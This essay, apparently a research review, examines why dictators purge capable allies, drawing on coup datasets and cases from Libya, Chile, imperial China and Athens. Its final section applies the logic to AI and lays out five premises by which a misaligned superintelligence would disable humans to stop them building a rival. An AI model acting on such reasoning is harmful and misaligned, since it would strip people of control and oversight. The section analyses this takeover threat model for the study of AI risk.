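In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first ruled as chairman of a council of 12 officers. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. The next year, several council members and some other officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi then cut the council to five members, and in 1977 he abolished it. He also began filling sensitive army and security posts with members of his tribe, and later his family.

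Timoneda and colleagues find the same general pattern in data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. Rulers tend to concentrate power in their own hands quickly after a failed coup, but not after a failed assassination or the start of a civil war. This suggests that surviving a challenge from insiders has an effect that danger in general doesn't. But coups may be more likely to fail against rulers who were already gaining strength, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the failed coup itself.

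Purges after failed coups are weaker evidence that rulers purge people for their capability than purges after successful coups, because some of the people removed really did try to overthrow the ruler. Sudduth finds that rulers who have survived a failed coup have about twice the odds of purging in a given year, but her count includes suspected plotters. Gaddafi's abolition of the whole council is stronger evidence, since it removed a body that could have restrained him whether or not its remaining members were loyal. Purges of the men who have just put a ruler in power are stronger evidence still, because those men recently risked their lives on his side.

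### Why a dangerous man may be left alone for years

Rulers have reason to purge capable people, and they can do so safely when the elites are temporarily weak. Suppose losing power is a loss of 100 to the ruler, and keeping a certain general carries an expected loss of 3. If purging the general would normally have a 5 percent chance of provoking a successful coup, the expected loss from the purge is at least 5, so the ruler leaves him alone. Just after the ruler defeats other plotters, that chance might fall to 1 percent. He then purges the general, who is exactly as capable and loyal as before.

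This also explains how ministers can become less secure over time while military purges are concentrated at the start of a coup leader's rule. Francois and colleagues count the years from the minister's appointment, while Sudduth counts them from the ruler's arrival in power. Officers who helped carry out the coup are dangerous to the new ruler from the first day, but a civilian minister needs time in office to become dangerous.

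The two accounts partly conflict. In the inner-circle model, ministers eventually stay loyal because any regime they founded would be fragile at first. But Sudduth finds that new coup leaders are unusually safe from coups in their first few years. If ministers know this, seizing power is more attractive than the model assumes, and the safe date should come later or not at all. Francois and colleagues similarly estimate that shortening a new leader's fragile period from 15 years to 12 cuts the average minister's time in office in Cameroon from 5.3 years to 4.1, because the leadership becomes more worth seizing. However, new coup leaders do face other dangers, such as foreign intervention.

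### Telling capability from poor performance

Sudduth's results on timing can't by themselves rule out that rulers remove officers for poor performance. A ruler who wants to remove an incompetent general also has to wait until the general's friends can't retaliate, so he too would purge more when coup risk is low.

It would be more informative to look at people who became more dangerous by performing well, such as a general who has just won a war. He should be safer than a colleague who lost if rulers remove people for poor performance, but in more danger if they remove people for capability, especially while other officers are too weak to help him. The choice of successor would also help distinguish the two motives, because a ruler who wanted better performance would look for someone more able, whereas one who feared the general would accept someone less able with a smaller following.

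*Purging Militaries* introduces a larger dataset, built on Sudduth's, that could help with part of this. The dataset covers 1,007 purges by 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005, and records the victims' positions and the apparent reasons for each purge. The reasons include popularity among other elites, plotting, incompetence and crime, so a researcher could separate popular rivals from suspected plotters. But according to the dataset's documentation, rulers can pass off a power grab as the removal of incompetent or criminal officers. A fair test would therefore need a measure of performance that the ruler didn't control, such as battlefield results from before the purge. If rulers purged victorious commanders more often than defeated ones of the same rank, and mostly when coup risk was low, poor performance would be a very unlikely explanation.

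## Who is purged: evidence from individual careers

Sudduth studies when rulers purge. Four other studies follow individual careers to find out whom rulers purge. The studies measure power in different ways: by when a person joined the regime, whether he had led soldiers or police, what post he held, or what he did in war. Some kinds of power are associated with a higher risk of being purged, and others with a lower risk.

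### Founding members

In *To Purge or Not to Purge*, Goldring and Matthews followed 572 members of the ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, from the Soviet Politburo to Gaddafi's council of officers. For each country they picked the body that actually made the decisions, which was sometimes the cabinet but often a party committee or a junta. They counted someone as purged only if he lost all his leadership positions, which matches the definition used here.

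Rulers purged 91 of the 572 elites. They purged 46 of the 145 in the first generation (31.72 percent) and 45 of the 427 who joined later (10.54 percent). The odds of being purged were 3.9 times as high for the first generation.

Goldring and Matthews then compared people within the same country, adjusting for age, years in the ruling body and a military or police background. The odds of being purged were still 3.1 times as high for first-generation elites as for later arrivals, with a 95 percent range of about 1.7 to 5.6. If a later arrival had a 10 percent chance of being purged, a similar first-generation elite would have a chance of about 26 percent.

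Founding members mostly serve under founding rulers, who may purge more people of every kind. Comparing only people who served under the same ruler accounts for this and lowers the ratio to about 2.2, which is only just statistically significant.

The result is weaker still in a survival analysis, which accounts for how long each person was at risk. Before controlling for age, the hazard rate of first-generation elites is 2.6 to 2.9 times that of the others. Controlling for age reduces the ratio to between 1.3 and 1.5, which could easily be due to chance. Goldring and Matthews nevertheless describe the survival analysis as supporting their finding.

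The adjustment for age is questionable because it uses a person's age when he left office. A man purged at 50 might have stayed until 70 if the ruler had spared him. His age at exit is partly a result of the purge, so adjusting for it can distort the comparison. Age at entry would have been a better choice.

Even if the difference is real, it may not be due to capability. Goldring and Matthews give three reasons why founding members are powerful: these members could bargain for their posts when the ruler badly needed partners, they filled their ministries with their own followers, and they know from seizing power together which colleagues they can trust. All three reasons are plausible, but the data don't measure any of them.

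Goldring and Matthews also point out that rulers screen later recruits for loyalty. Founding members got their places without that screening, so they may be both more powerful and less reliable than their successors. Hitler's first cabinet is an extreme case, since most of its members weren't Nazis. The overall result doesn't depend on Germany or any other single country, but the same ambiguity applies to all of them.

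Adjusting for whether a person took part in a coup attempt barely changes the result, and the odds are still about 2.8 times as high for founding members. Open rebellion doesn't explain the difference, then, though quieter disloyalty might. A military or police background, a more direct measure of capability, makes no clear difference. The estimated odds are 1.3 times as high for people with that background, but the data are compatible with anything from half to three times the odds.

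### Soldiers and coup plotters

In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews study 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power between 1948 and 2000 through coups that replaced a whole regime. They recorded whether each member had recently held a leading post in the armed forces or security services, and whether he had played a major part in the coup. The table shows the purges they found.

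| | Chief plotters of the coup | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commanders of soldiers or police | 14 of 82 (17%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) | 18 of 196 (9%) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 (11%) | 12 of 84 (14%) | 13 of 93 (14%) |

Overall, the commanders were slightly less likely to be purged than the civilians, though with only 31 purges that difference could be chance. They should have been more likely to be purged if rulers simply targeted whoever had the best means of overthrowing them. The gap between commanders and civilians is much clearer among people who hadn't been chief plotters. After adjusting for length of service, earlier purges and other differences, Goldring and Matthews estimate that among these people, a civilian had about a 4.9 percent chance of being purged in a given year, and a commander about 0.5 percent.

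They argue that commanders are safe because the ruler needs them against uprisings and foreign enemies, and so would lose a lot by purging them. This is the case in which the ruler's loss from removing an ally grows faster than the danger the ally poses. A ruler who merely feared a mutiny would also leave his commanders alone, so armed power protects them under either explanation. The data can't distinguish between the two.

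This counts only partly against the capability rule, because rulers choose their commanders. Suppose a commander is four times as capable as a civilian, but the ruler gives commands only to men he trusts. He thinks a typical commander has a 2 percent chance of turning on him and a typical civilian 15 percent. By Singer's formula, the commander is about half the threat (4 × 2 = 8, against 1 × 15 = 15). The ruler would purge more civilians than commanders, even though he would fear the commander more if he trusted both equally.

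Commanders who had led the coup were almost five times as likely to be purged as other commanders. Goldring and Matthews offer two reasons, one about intention and the other about capability. The chief plotters had already shown that they were willing to overthrow a ruler. They also had the strongest claim to a share of power and could fill their part of the armed forces with followers loyal to them.

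Actual purges tend to involve both the capability to challenge the dictator and disloyalty. Gustavo Leigh, the head of Chile's air force, sat on the junta that took power in 1973. He later tried to stop Augusto Pinochet from amassing power, and there were rumours that air force officers wanted to make Leigh president. Pinochet expelled him from the junta and the air force. Leigh had a following, but he had also openly opposed Pinochet, so his expulsion isn't a clear example of a purge for capability alone.

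In Iraq, Hardan al-Tikriti led the soldiers who captured the prime minister in the 1968 coup, and became defence minister. Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, convinced President al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting against him, and al-Bakr purged al-Tikriti. Nine years later Hussein forced al-Bakr out. Goldring and Matthews don't count Hussein as a chief plotter in 1968 because he commanded no significant forces, so the number of soldiers each man commanded would have been a poor guide to which council member most threatened al-Bakr.

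These comparisons rest on small numbers. When Goldring and Matthews also counted forced resignations as purges, the total for commanders who hadn't led the coup rose from four to seven, or 6 percent, and the difference between the two kinds of commander was still statistically significant. But we can learn very little about civilian plotters from the data. There were only nine, and five of the eight who escaped a purge were communists in Czechoslovakia, where civilians had largely run the coup.

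### The generals of founding emperors

In imperial China, high command seems to have been more dangerous. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (Wong and Chan, 2021) uses the official dynastic histories to study the officers who served the founding emperors of seven dynasties. It records each officer's experience, rank and manner of death. Its statistical method allows for competing risks, since an officer who dies of illness, for example, can no longer be executed.

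The emperors were more likely to execute commanders than other officers, especially commanders who had made their reputations before the dynasty began. But they were less likely to execute officers who had fought in more battles. If battles measure military ability, this goes against the idea that rulers purge people for their ability. But battles may also measure how useful an officer had been to the emperor and how many chances to desert he had passed up.

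The emperors rarely executed their relatives but often took away their titles. Wong and Chan think this is because relatives could compete for the throne by right of birth. Purges also became more frequent towards the end of an emperor's life, which they interpret as an attempt to protect his heir. That would be a reason to remove even a loyal general, who might not be loyal to the heir.

The official histories are not neutral, as the story of Han Xin's plot shows. They are more reliable on an officer's rank and how he died than on whether he was guilty, and Wong and Chan mostly need the former. A bigger limitation is that founding emperors were unusual rulers. They had conquered the country with the help of generals who had reputations of their own, some of whom had recently been their equals.

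In all three studies, the people at greatest risk had some power that the ruler hadn't given them. The generals, the chief plotters of modern coups and first-generation elites had all helped the ruler win power, so they didn't owe him all their standing. Ordinary commanders who joined a coup regime were fairly safe. A ruler can more easily take back power that he gave, and he can give it to people he trusts, so the pattern may be due to capability, loyalty or both.

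### Ministers after a failed coup

*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger sample of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. It compares ministers' chances of removal after a failed coup with those in other years. Removal here means losing a place in the cabinet, so not every removal was a purge.

Rulers replace an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup, according to *The Morning After*, the researchers' own summary on the JOP Blog. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis in *Replication of The Morning After* and reproduced the original results exactly. The findings on individual ministers also held when they used other statistical methods.

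The estimates for defence ministers show that a powerful post can both protect and endanger its holder. In years without a failed coup, a defence minister is about 5 percentage points less likely to be removed than a minister with an ordinary portfolio. After a failed coup, the chance of removal rises by 20 points for the defence minister and 8.5 points for the ordinary minister, which makes the defence minister about 6 points more likely to be removed.

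The purge rule can explain this reversal. Suppose the ruler expects a loss of 3 from keeping a defence minister and a loss of 5 from removing him. The ruler keeps him. If a failed coup then makes the ruler think the minister is twice as likely as before to attempt one, the expected loss from keeping him rises to 6 and the ruler removes him. The minister is no more capable than before, but his capability is a greater threat because the ruler thinks he is more likely to use it.

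But a defence minister whose soldiers have just attempted a coup has also failed at his job, and he may have been involved. Either would be a reason to dismiss him even if he couldn't stage a coup himself. High rank also increases the risk of removal only at the very top. After a failed coup, the chance of removal rises by 37 percentage points for prime ministers and for presidents who aren't the real ruler. For vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers it rises by 11 percentage points, about the same as for junior ministers.

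Bokobza and her co-authors could not observe loyalty, so they inferred it from how long a minister had served and whether he belonged to the ruler's party. After a failed coup, the chance of removal rises by 14 percentage points for ministers with less than two years' experience, but only by about 4 for those with more than six. It rises by 17 points for ministers from another party and by 5 for members of the ruler's own. The increases of 4 and 5 points are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

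Neither sign measures loyalty alone. Francois and colleagues use years in office to measure a minister's growing *ability* to stage a coup. If they are right, the veterans whom rulers keep after a failed coup are the more capable ministers, and the result counts against the capability rule. If Bokobza and her co-authors are right, the result shows that rulers spare people they trust. Rulers have also had years to dismiss any veterans they distrusted, so those who remain are a selected group.

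Party membership is a similarly flawed measure of loyalty. A minister from another party may be less loyal, but he may also have the backing of an organisation that doesn't answer to the ruler. An ambitious man may also join the ruler's party just to look loyal.

With those reservations, the study includes a comparison that comes close to what the stronger claim about purges requires. It sorts ministers both by the importance of their responsibilities and by their signs of loyalty. Oswald and colleagues give these increases in the chance of removal after a failed coup:

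| | Weak signs of loyalty | Strong signs of loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High responsibility | 19.6 points | 6.7 points |
| Low responsibility | 8.8 points | 3.6 points |

At either level of apparent loyalty, ministers with more responsibility face an increase about twice as large as those with less. We would expect roughly this pattern if rulers multiplied capability by intention, as Singer's formula does. But neither figure in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the doubling among apparently loyal ministers could be due to chance.

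Signs of loyalty also seem to protect people in powerful posts a lot. Even in years without a failed coup, important ministers with strong signs of loyalty are 4.6 percentage points less likely to be removed than those with weak ones. After a failed coup, the gap is about 17.5 points.

### The two claims, and a better test

The weaker claim, that capability makes a purge more likely, seems to be true of some kinds of capability and not others. Founding members, chief plotters and generals with their own reputations were in more danger than their colleagues. Commanders who hadn't led the coup were in less danger than civilians. Defence ministers were safer than most ministers before a failed coup but less safe after one. A ruler's allies therefore can't judge their risk from their power alone. That risk also depends on where their power came from, how much the ruler needs it and whether something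 has recently frightened him.

The stronger claim, that capability increases the risk of being purged whether or not a person is loyal, remains mostly untested. The comparison of ministers by responsibility and loyalty is consistent with this claim, but the evidence is clearest for ministers whose loyalty was in doubt. The evidence on apparently loyal ministers, who matter most to the claim, is too imprecise to confirm or reject it.

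A better test would use what the ruler believed about each officer's loyalty. If a dictatorship falls and its archives open, the secret police files may show how officials rated each officer's loyalty before the ruler decided whom to purge. A researcher could then compare officers who had different loyalty ratings but held the same rank and commanded similar units equally far from the capital. If rulers purged the doubtful officers more often than the trusted ones, loyalty mattered even with capability held fixed. Comparing officers with the same loyalty rating but different commands would test the stronger claim that rulers purge officers for their capability.

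Such a study would have to be large. If rulers purged 10 percent of the doubtful officers and 5 percent of the trusted ones, a researcher would need about 430 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 860, is more people than either of Goldring and Matthews's datasets contains. No politburo or junta is that big, so the study would have to include colonels and brigadiers as well as the top leadership.

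The ratings would also have to predate the purge, since officials may have written later ones to justify it. Even early ratings could mislead if the police treated a large following as a sign of disloyalty in itself, as the Chinese authorities may have done when they accused Zhang Youxia of forming cliques. The researcher would need files that record what an officer said and did, so that someone who didn't know his rank or his fate could rate his loyalty again.

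Failed coups offer another way to compare equally capable people. Some officers defend the ruler, while others of the same rank happen to be stationed too far away to choose a side. If loyalty protects people, the defenders should be safer afterwards. But an officer who saves the ruler may become famous for it, which would make him more capable than those who were away. The comparison would work best for officers whose part in defeating the coup never became widely known.

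## Removing power without killing, and how able allies try to survive

A ruler who decides that an ally is too powerful can try to take away his power instead of killing him. This works well if the power comes from an office, but badly if it comes from the man himself, like Han Xin's skill or a victorious general's fame.

Dismissal can even increase the danger to the ruler, because it gives the man a grievance. The fairly loyal general in the earlier example had a 5 percent chance of attempting a coup and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if he tried, so the danger to the ruler was 3 percent. Suppose dismissal makes him four times as likely to try, raising that chance to 20 percent. If his power came from his command, his chance of success might fall to 2 percent, which would reduce the danger to 0.4 percent. But if it came mostly from his fame, his chance of success might fall only to 30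 percent, and the danger would double to 6 percent. Dismissing an ally makes the ruler safer only if it cuts the ally's capability by a larger factor than it raises his willingness to act.

### Ostracism

The Athenians removed powerful men without ruining them. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, the citizens met about two months later and each handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with a name on it. On the usual reading of the sources, at least 6,000 had to vote. The man with the most votes had to leave within ten days and stay away for ten years, but he kept his property and citizenship. Nobody had to charge him with anything, and he had no chance to defend himself.

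The Athenians first used the procedure in 487 BC. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, they spent three years expelling friends of the former tyrants and then began to remove anyone else who seemed too powerful. Individual voters had other motives too. On some surviving potsherds, voters called the man they named a traitor or a friend of the Persians, so they were judging his conduct or intentions. Plutarch tells of a man who couldn't write and who, not recognising Aristides, asked him to put "Aristides" on his potsherd. The man's only complaint was that he was tired of hearing everyone call Aristides "the Just".

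The Athenians banished Aristides in 482 and recalled him two years later, when Persia invaded and they needed commanders. They couldn't have done that if they had killed him. Banishing Themistocles, who had led them to victory over the Persian fleet, turned out less well. After they voted him out in about 471, his enemies accused him of plotting with Persia, and he fled there and ended up governing a city for the Persian king. Banishment had removed him from his position in Athens but left him able to use his talents for Persia.

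Ten years' exile was a mild penalty that suited a democracy better than it would have suited a tyrant. The worst a returning Athenian could do was become a leading politician again, but a rival allowed back by a tyrant might overthrow and kill him.

### Song Taizu's banquet

Song Taizu founded China's Song dynasty in 960, when he was a general serving a child emperor. In the official version, his soldiers woke him one morning, put a yellow robe on him as a sign that he was emperor, and wouldn't let him refuse. Many historians suspect he arranged it.

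Taizu's adviser Zhao Pu soon urged him to take the palace armies away from Shi Shouxin and the other generals who had supported him. In the twelfth-century historian Li Tao's account, Taizu objected that these men would never betray him. Zhao Pu said he wasn't worried about that either, but he had watched the generals and doubted that they could control their subordinates. If the soldiers revolted, the generals might have no choice but to join them.

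In 961 Taizu invited the generals to drink with him and told them he never slept soundly, because anyone would want his place. They protested their loyalty. He replied that they might mean it, but their men might one day want riches and throw a yellow robe over one of them, and he would be unable to refuse. When they begged him to tell them what to do, he suggested they give up their troops, buy good land and houses, spend their days drinking and listening to singing girls, and marry their children into his family. The next day they all resigned, saying they were ill.

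If these conversations took place, they show that Taizu removed men he believed to be loyal, and most other cases lack such evidence. The soldiers were the ones with dangerous intentions. Zhao Pu complained that the generals were too weak to control their men, so he did not think them too able either. The generals were dangerous because of the posts they held, so Taizu could end the danger by taking the posts back.

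There are good reasons to doubt the story. Li Tao himself noted that the official records left it out. The earliest versions come from the early eleventh century, and later ones have more dialogue. Some modern historians point out that Taizu's mother had died only weeks before the date Li Tao gives, so the court should have been in mourning. It is much more certain that the generals lost their palace commands around this time, took provincial posts and lived comfortably.

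The generals had to trust Taizu not to kill them once they had no troops, and nobody could force him to keep his word. But he had little reason to break it, because a general without soldiers was hardly a threat and killing one would have alarmed the commanders still in post. Liu Bang couldn't have made Han Xin such a convincing offer, because he had already taken Han Xin's army away twice and still had reason to fear him.

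### Moving officials around

A ruler can also prevent an official's power from growing. *Designing Heaven's Will* (2021) describes imperial China's rule of avoidance, which barred officials from serving in their home regions, where they might build up power. The government also assigned officials to posts by lot, which made it harder for local clans to influence appointments and meant the emperor didn't have to make every choice himself.

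Haile Selassie, the last emperor of Ethiopia, similarly moved his most powerful subordinates from post to post. In ADST's *The Last Emperor* (2015), an oral history from an American diplomatic archive, a speaker recalls that the emperor made generals into governors and governors into ministers, and "shuffled the military and police constantly". He also had three or four intelligence services spying on each other.

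The political scientist Josef Woldense studied these appointments in *The Ruler's Game of Musical Chairs* (2018). Cliques form among people who work close together and get to know each other, he explains in Metta Center's *How to Prevent a Political Coup*, and shuffling separates them before the relationship matures. Suppose two officials need three years together before either would risk mentioning a coup to the other. A ruler who moves them every two years prevents that conversation without dismissing anyone. (A much-travelled official does acquire acquaintances all over the government, though, and some of them might be useful to him later.)

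Shuffling officials deprives the ruler of expertise, since nobody stays long enough to learn a job. Haile Selassie's officials also learned that it was safer to consult him before doing anything unusual. Only he had a full view of the system, so it depended on his energy. The commander of his own bodyguard attempted a coup in 1960. Shuffling ministers and generals had done little to stop junior officers and ordinary soldiers from organising, and in 1974, when the emperor was 82, a committee of them overthrew him.

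Even so, rulers who move officials between posts seem to last longer than rulers who dismiss them. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compares the two practices in dictatorships' cabinets from 1967 to 2020. The median dictator dismisses about one in seven of his top officials each year and moves a similar share to other posts. Dismissals are associated with a higher risk that the ruler loses power, and reshuffles with a lower one. Baturo and Olar argue that both make it harder for officials to coordinate, but an official who expects another post still wants the regime to survive.

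Their main example is Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. Of the eight men who headed his security police between 1994 and 2020, one retired. The others became ambassadors, heads of state-owned companies, defence minister or secretary of the Security Council. When mass protests nearly brought Lukashenko down in 2020, he reassigned the officials who had failed to foresee them, and almost none of the elite deserted him.

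A secure ruler can risk keeping people on, so security might explain the reshuffles rather than result from them. Baturo and Olar adjust for several measures of a ruler's strength and for the cohesion of his elite, and the link between reshuffling and survival remains. They acknowledge that they can't prove causation. A ruler who has good reasons to trust his colleagues would both reshuffle more and survive longer, and no dataset records those reasons.

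### Paying a strong deputy

A ruler who needs an able deputy can give him enough income and other benefits of power, known as rents, to make a coup unattractive. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a model in which the ruler decides whether a deputy is worth the rents needed to keep him loyal.

Suppose a deputy would bring the ruler an extra 40, and the ruler's position is worth 100 to whoever holds it. If the deputy would win a fight for power 60 percent of the time, the ruler has to give him at least 60, which is more than he brings in, so the ruler does better without him. If the ruler is so able that the deputy would win only 25 percent of the time, 25 is enough, and the ruler gains 15 by employing him. But if the position were worth 200, even this able ruler would have to give the deputy 50, and would do better without him.

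Gehlbach names three outcomes of the model after historical rulers and deputies. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man, as the model predicts for a bumbling ruler or one with very large rents to protect. Most dictators choose a moderately competent deputy, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very able ruler can risk having a very able deputy. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his rule on İsmet İnönü, a talented soldier and diplomat. Atatürk replaced him as prime minister in 1937 after they quarrelled, but did not harm him, and İnönü succeeded him as president the next year.

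In this model, a ruler judges his deputy by capability and responds by paying him more. The Molotov outcome also affects how much we can learn from purges. If dictators avoid appointing the ablest people, they never need to purge them, so data on purges will understate how much rulers fear ability.

### How rulers punish the people they purge

Even rulers who purge an ally usually let him live. In *To Purge or Not to Purge*, Goldring and Matthews recorded what happened to the 91 people purged in their sample.

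| Harshest punishment within three years | First-generation elites | Later arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 45 |

Rulers executed about a quarter of the 91 purged elites. They imprisoned half of the first-generation elites and executed 4 percent, whereas they imprisoned 18 percent of the others and executed 44 percent. This difference in the use of prison and execution remains when Goldring and Matthews adjust for age and military background. The researchers find no clear evidence that rulers prefer prison to exile for first-generation elites.

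They argue that prison is the safest way to deal with a dangerous man, because the alternatives leave the ruler exposed:

- **Release.** President Agostinho Neto of Angola had his party's Politburo expel Nito Alves, then let him go while the investigation continued. Alves used his freedom to organise a coup in 1977. It failed, but his men killed seven hostages from the elite, and Neto then had him executed.
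- **Exile.** Stalin expelled Leon Trotsky from the Soviet Union, and Trotsky spent his exile attacking him in print and giving disaffected communists an alternative to follow.
- **Execution.** Killing a popular man may provoke his supporters and persuade other elites that none of them is safe. Francisco Macías, the first president of Equatorial Guinea, had about ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered, according to one estimate, and his own nephew overthrew him.

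A prisoner can't easily plot, and his followers have to find new patrons. Goldring and Matthews add that the arrest of Muhammad bin Nayef in 2020, three years after he lost his place as Saudi crown prince, removed him as a rival without provoking the rest of the royal family to retaliate. Prison isn't a sure safeguard either, because a prisoner may return to power. Poland's communists imprisoned their former leader Władysław Gomułka in 1951, and he was running the country again five years later.

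If they are right, capability makes a man more likely to be purged but less likely to die for it. But the three-year limit leaves out delayed killings. Grigory Zinoviev lost his seat on the Soviet Politburo in 1926 and Stalin had him shot in 1936, so his execution wouldn't count. A few episodes could also account for many of the executions of later arrivals, because Stalin and Saddam Hussein each killed several members of their ruling bodies at once. The founding emperors of China also don't fit the pattern, since they executed prominent commanders more often than other officers.

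### How allies protect themselves

An ally who knows that his ruler sees capable people as threats can try to look less capable. The Roman emperor Claudius claimed that he survived the reign of his nephew Caligula by pretending to be stupid. According to Suetonius, nobody believed him, and someone published a book arguing that no one pretends to be a fool.

Xiao He, Liu Bang's chief minister, went further and damaged his own reputation. Sima Qian writes that while Liu Bang was away fighting a rebellion in 196 BC, he kept sending messengers to ask what Xiao He was doing. One of Xiao He's guests warned him that the emperor was worried about his popularity around the capital, and advised him to buy up land cheaply and make himself disliked. Xiao He did so, and Liu Bang was delighted. When Liu Bang came home and people complained that Xiao He had forced them to sell, he laughed and told Xiao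 He to apologise to them himself.

Xiao He then asked the emperor to let the people farm some unused land in the imperial park. Liu Bang was furious, accused him of taking merchants' money and put him in chains. An officer got him released by pointing out that Xiao He had held the capital during years of war and could have taken the whole west of the empire.

The general Wang Jian tried to avoid suspicion by asking his ruler for property. In 224 BC the king of Qin, later China's first emperor, gave him 600,000 men, almost the whole army, to conquer the state of Chu. Wang Jian asked for fields, houses and gardens before he left, and sent back five more requests on the way. When someone told him he was overdoing it, he said the king trusted nobody and would suspect him unless he seemed to care only about providing for his family.

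Wang Jian's requests were a weak signal, because a general who planned to rebel could have asked for gardens too. At most, they gave him property he would lose if he broke away and set himself up in Chu. Xiao He's land purchases were better evidence of loyalty because they meant giving up something a rebel would need, which also made him less dangerous if he was disloyal. But we depend on Sima Qian for what both men said in private, and he liked stories about clever advice.

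An ally can also give up his power. Sima Qian tells of two ministers, Fan Li and Wen Zhong, who helped King Goujian of Yue destroy a rival kingdom. Fan Li left the country at once and wrote to warn Wen Zhong that the hunter boils his hounds when the hares are dead. Wen Zhong stayed, but claimed to be ill and stopped going to court. Somebody accused him of planning a revolt, and the king sent him a sword to kill himself with. Living near the palace, Wen Zhong had remained within the king's reach, and he was as capable as before.

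If an ally can't make himself look harmless or get away, he may strike first. Teodoro Obiang was Macías's nephew and deputy defence minister, and Goldring and Matthews write that he feared he would be next. In 1979 he led a coup, captured Macías, and had him tried and executed by firing squad. Fear probably wasn't his only motive, since he took the presidency and kept it for decades. He also commanded soldiers, which most of the murdered ministers presumably did not.

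### When loyalty earns no safety

If a ruler purges by capability alone, a loyal ally runs the same risk as an equally capable disloyal one. Loyalty then makes no one safer, so the ruler loses one of his best means of keeping people loyal.

Suppose a general values his post at 55 and the ruler's job at 100, and has a 60 percent chance of success if he launches a coup. He needs a year to prepare, and the ruler may purge him before he is ready, leaving him with nothing.

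| How the ruler purges | Chance of a purge if loyal | Chance of a purge if plotting | Value of staying loyal | Value of plotting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On evidence of disloyalty | 5% | 60% | 52 | 24 |
| By capability alone | 40% | 40% | 33 | 36 |

The general stays loyal under a ruler who looks for evidence but plots under one who purges by capability. Under the second ruler, the risk of a purge reduces the value of his post and of a coup by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect his choice, and he plots because the coup is worth 60 to him and the post only 55. A general who valued his post at 80 would stay loyal under either ruler. The capability rule therefore provokes plots among allies who are only moderately content.

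The general could also lower his risk by becoming less capable, as Xiao He did. This would make the ruler safer but the army worse.

A ruler has good reason to show his allies that they can be safe. In 201 BC Liu Bang noticed his generals sitting in groups and talking, and his adviser Zhang Liang told him that they were plotting a revolt because they feared he would kill them over past offences. Zhang Liang asked Liu Bang which man he was known to hate most. Liu Bang named Yong Chi, whom he had wanted to kill but had spared because of his great services. On Zhang Liang's advice, Liu Bang publicly made Yong Chi a marquis, and the other generals concluded that they were safe.

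Most rulers probably consider loyalty as well as capability when deciding whom to purge. After failed coups, ministers with strong signs of loyalty are much safer than colleagues who lack them but have equally important jobs. Allies have more reason to plot as the gap in risk between the loyal and the disloyal narrows, even if it never closes.

### Do purges keep rulers in power?

If purges frighten loyal allies into plotting, they should lead to more coups. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) find that the estimated risk of a successful coup rose with the number of purges in a year, across 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004. Purges two and three years earlier also predict coups, but the result for purges one year earlier falls just short of statistical significance.

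Bove and Rivera measure purges with a count, drawn from the New York Times, of episodes in which a government jailed or executed opponents "within the ranks of the regime or the opposition". This differs from the definition of a purge used here because it includes attacks on outsiders and omits allies who only lost their jobs. They used the count because they knew of no better measure.

It is also uncertain whether purges cause coups. Bove and Rivera found no sign that coups lead to purges, which makes one form of reverse causation less likely. But a conspiracy could cause both if the ruler arrests some of the plotters and the rest overthrow him. Looking at purges from earlier years helps rule this out only if conspiracies are short. On the other hand, Sudduth found that rulers prefer to purge when the risk of a coup is low, which suggests that the true effect of purges could be larger than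 it looks.

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Among authoritarian leaders who survived a coup attempt, those who purged more harshly stayed in power longer. Democratic leaders gained nothing from purging.

Both findings could be right, because a failed coup exposes real plotters for the ruler to remove. His remaining allies can see why those people were removed and conclude that loyalty still offers some protection. When he purges people without a provocation, his allies learn that it could happen to anyone. Bove and Rivera argue that elites are most likely to turn on a ruler when his violence seems unfair or unpredictable.

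But only rulers who were already strong may have been able to carry out a harsh purge after a failed coup, in which case they would have lasted longer even without it. The harshness of the purges also fits poorly with the idea that they worked because they were carefully targeted, since Easton and Siverson expect leaders to use the opportunity to remove potential rivals as well as known ones. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare rulers who punished only the people involved in a failed coup with rulers of similar strength who also removed powerful bystanders. If the second group faced more coups afterwards, purging for capability would have made them less safe.

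## The argument applied to AI: humans as possible makers of a rival

Some writers on AI risk expect a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, to reason about humans much as a fearful ruler reasons about his generals. Humans themselves might be no match for it. But having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be strong enough to compete with the first for control of resources or the future. The first would then have a reason to take away humans' ability to build AIs, even if nobody had threatened it.

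### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence exists, and humans would oppose its goals if they understood them.
2. People who built one such system could build another.
3. A rival AI could take resources from the existing one, or destroy it.
4. Humans' present goodwill does not remove their ability to build a rival.
5. Disabling humans costs the AI less than the danger they pose.

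The AI therefore has reason to disable humans, including those who wish it no harm. Disabling them means ending their ability to build a rival, which need not involve killing anyone.

Much of the wider dispute about AI risk is over whether a misaligned superintelligence will exist. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* starts its outline of the general case earlier, with reasons to expect superhuman systems to pursue goals, such as that goal-directed systems may be commercially valuable or that training may produce them by accident. The rival argument also needs this step, because an AI without goals would have no reason to oppose a competitor.

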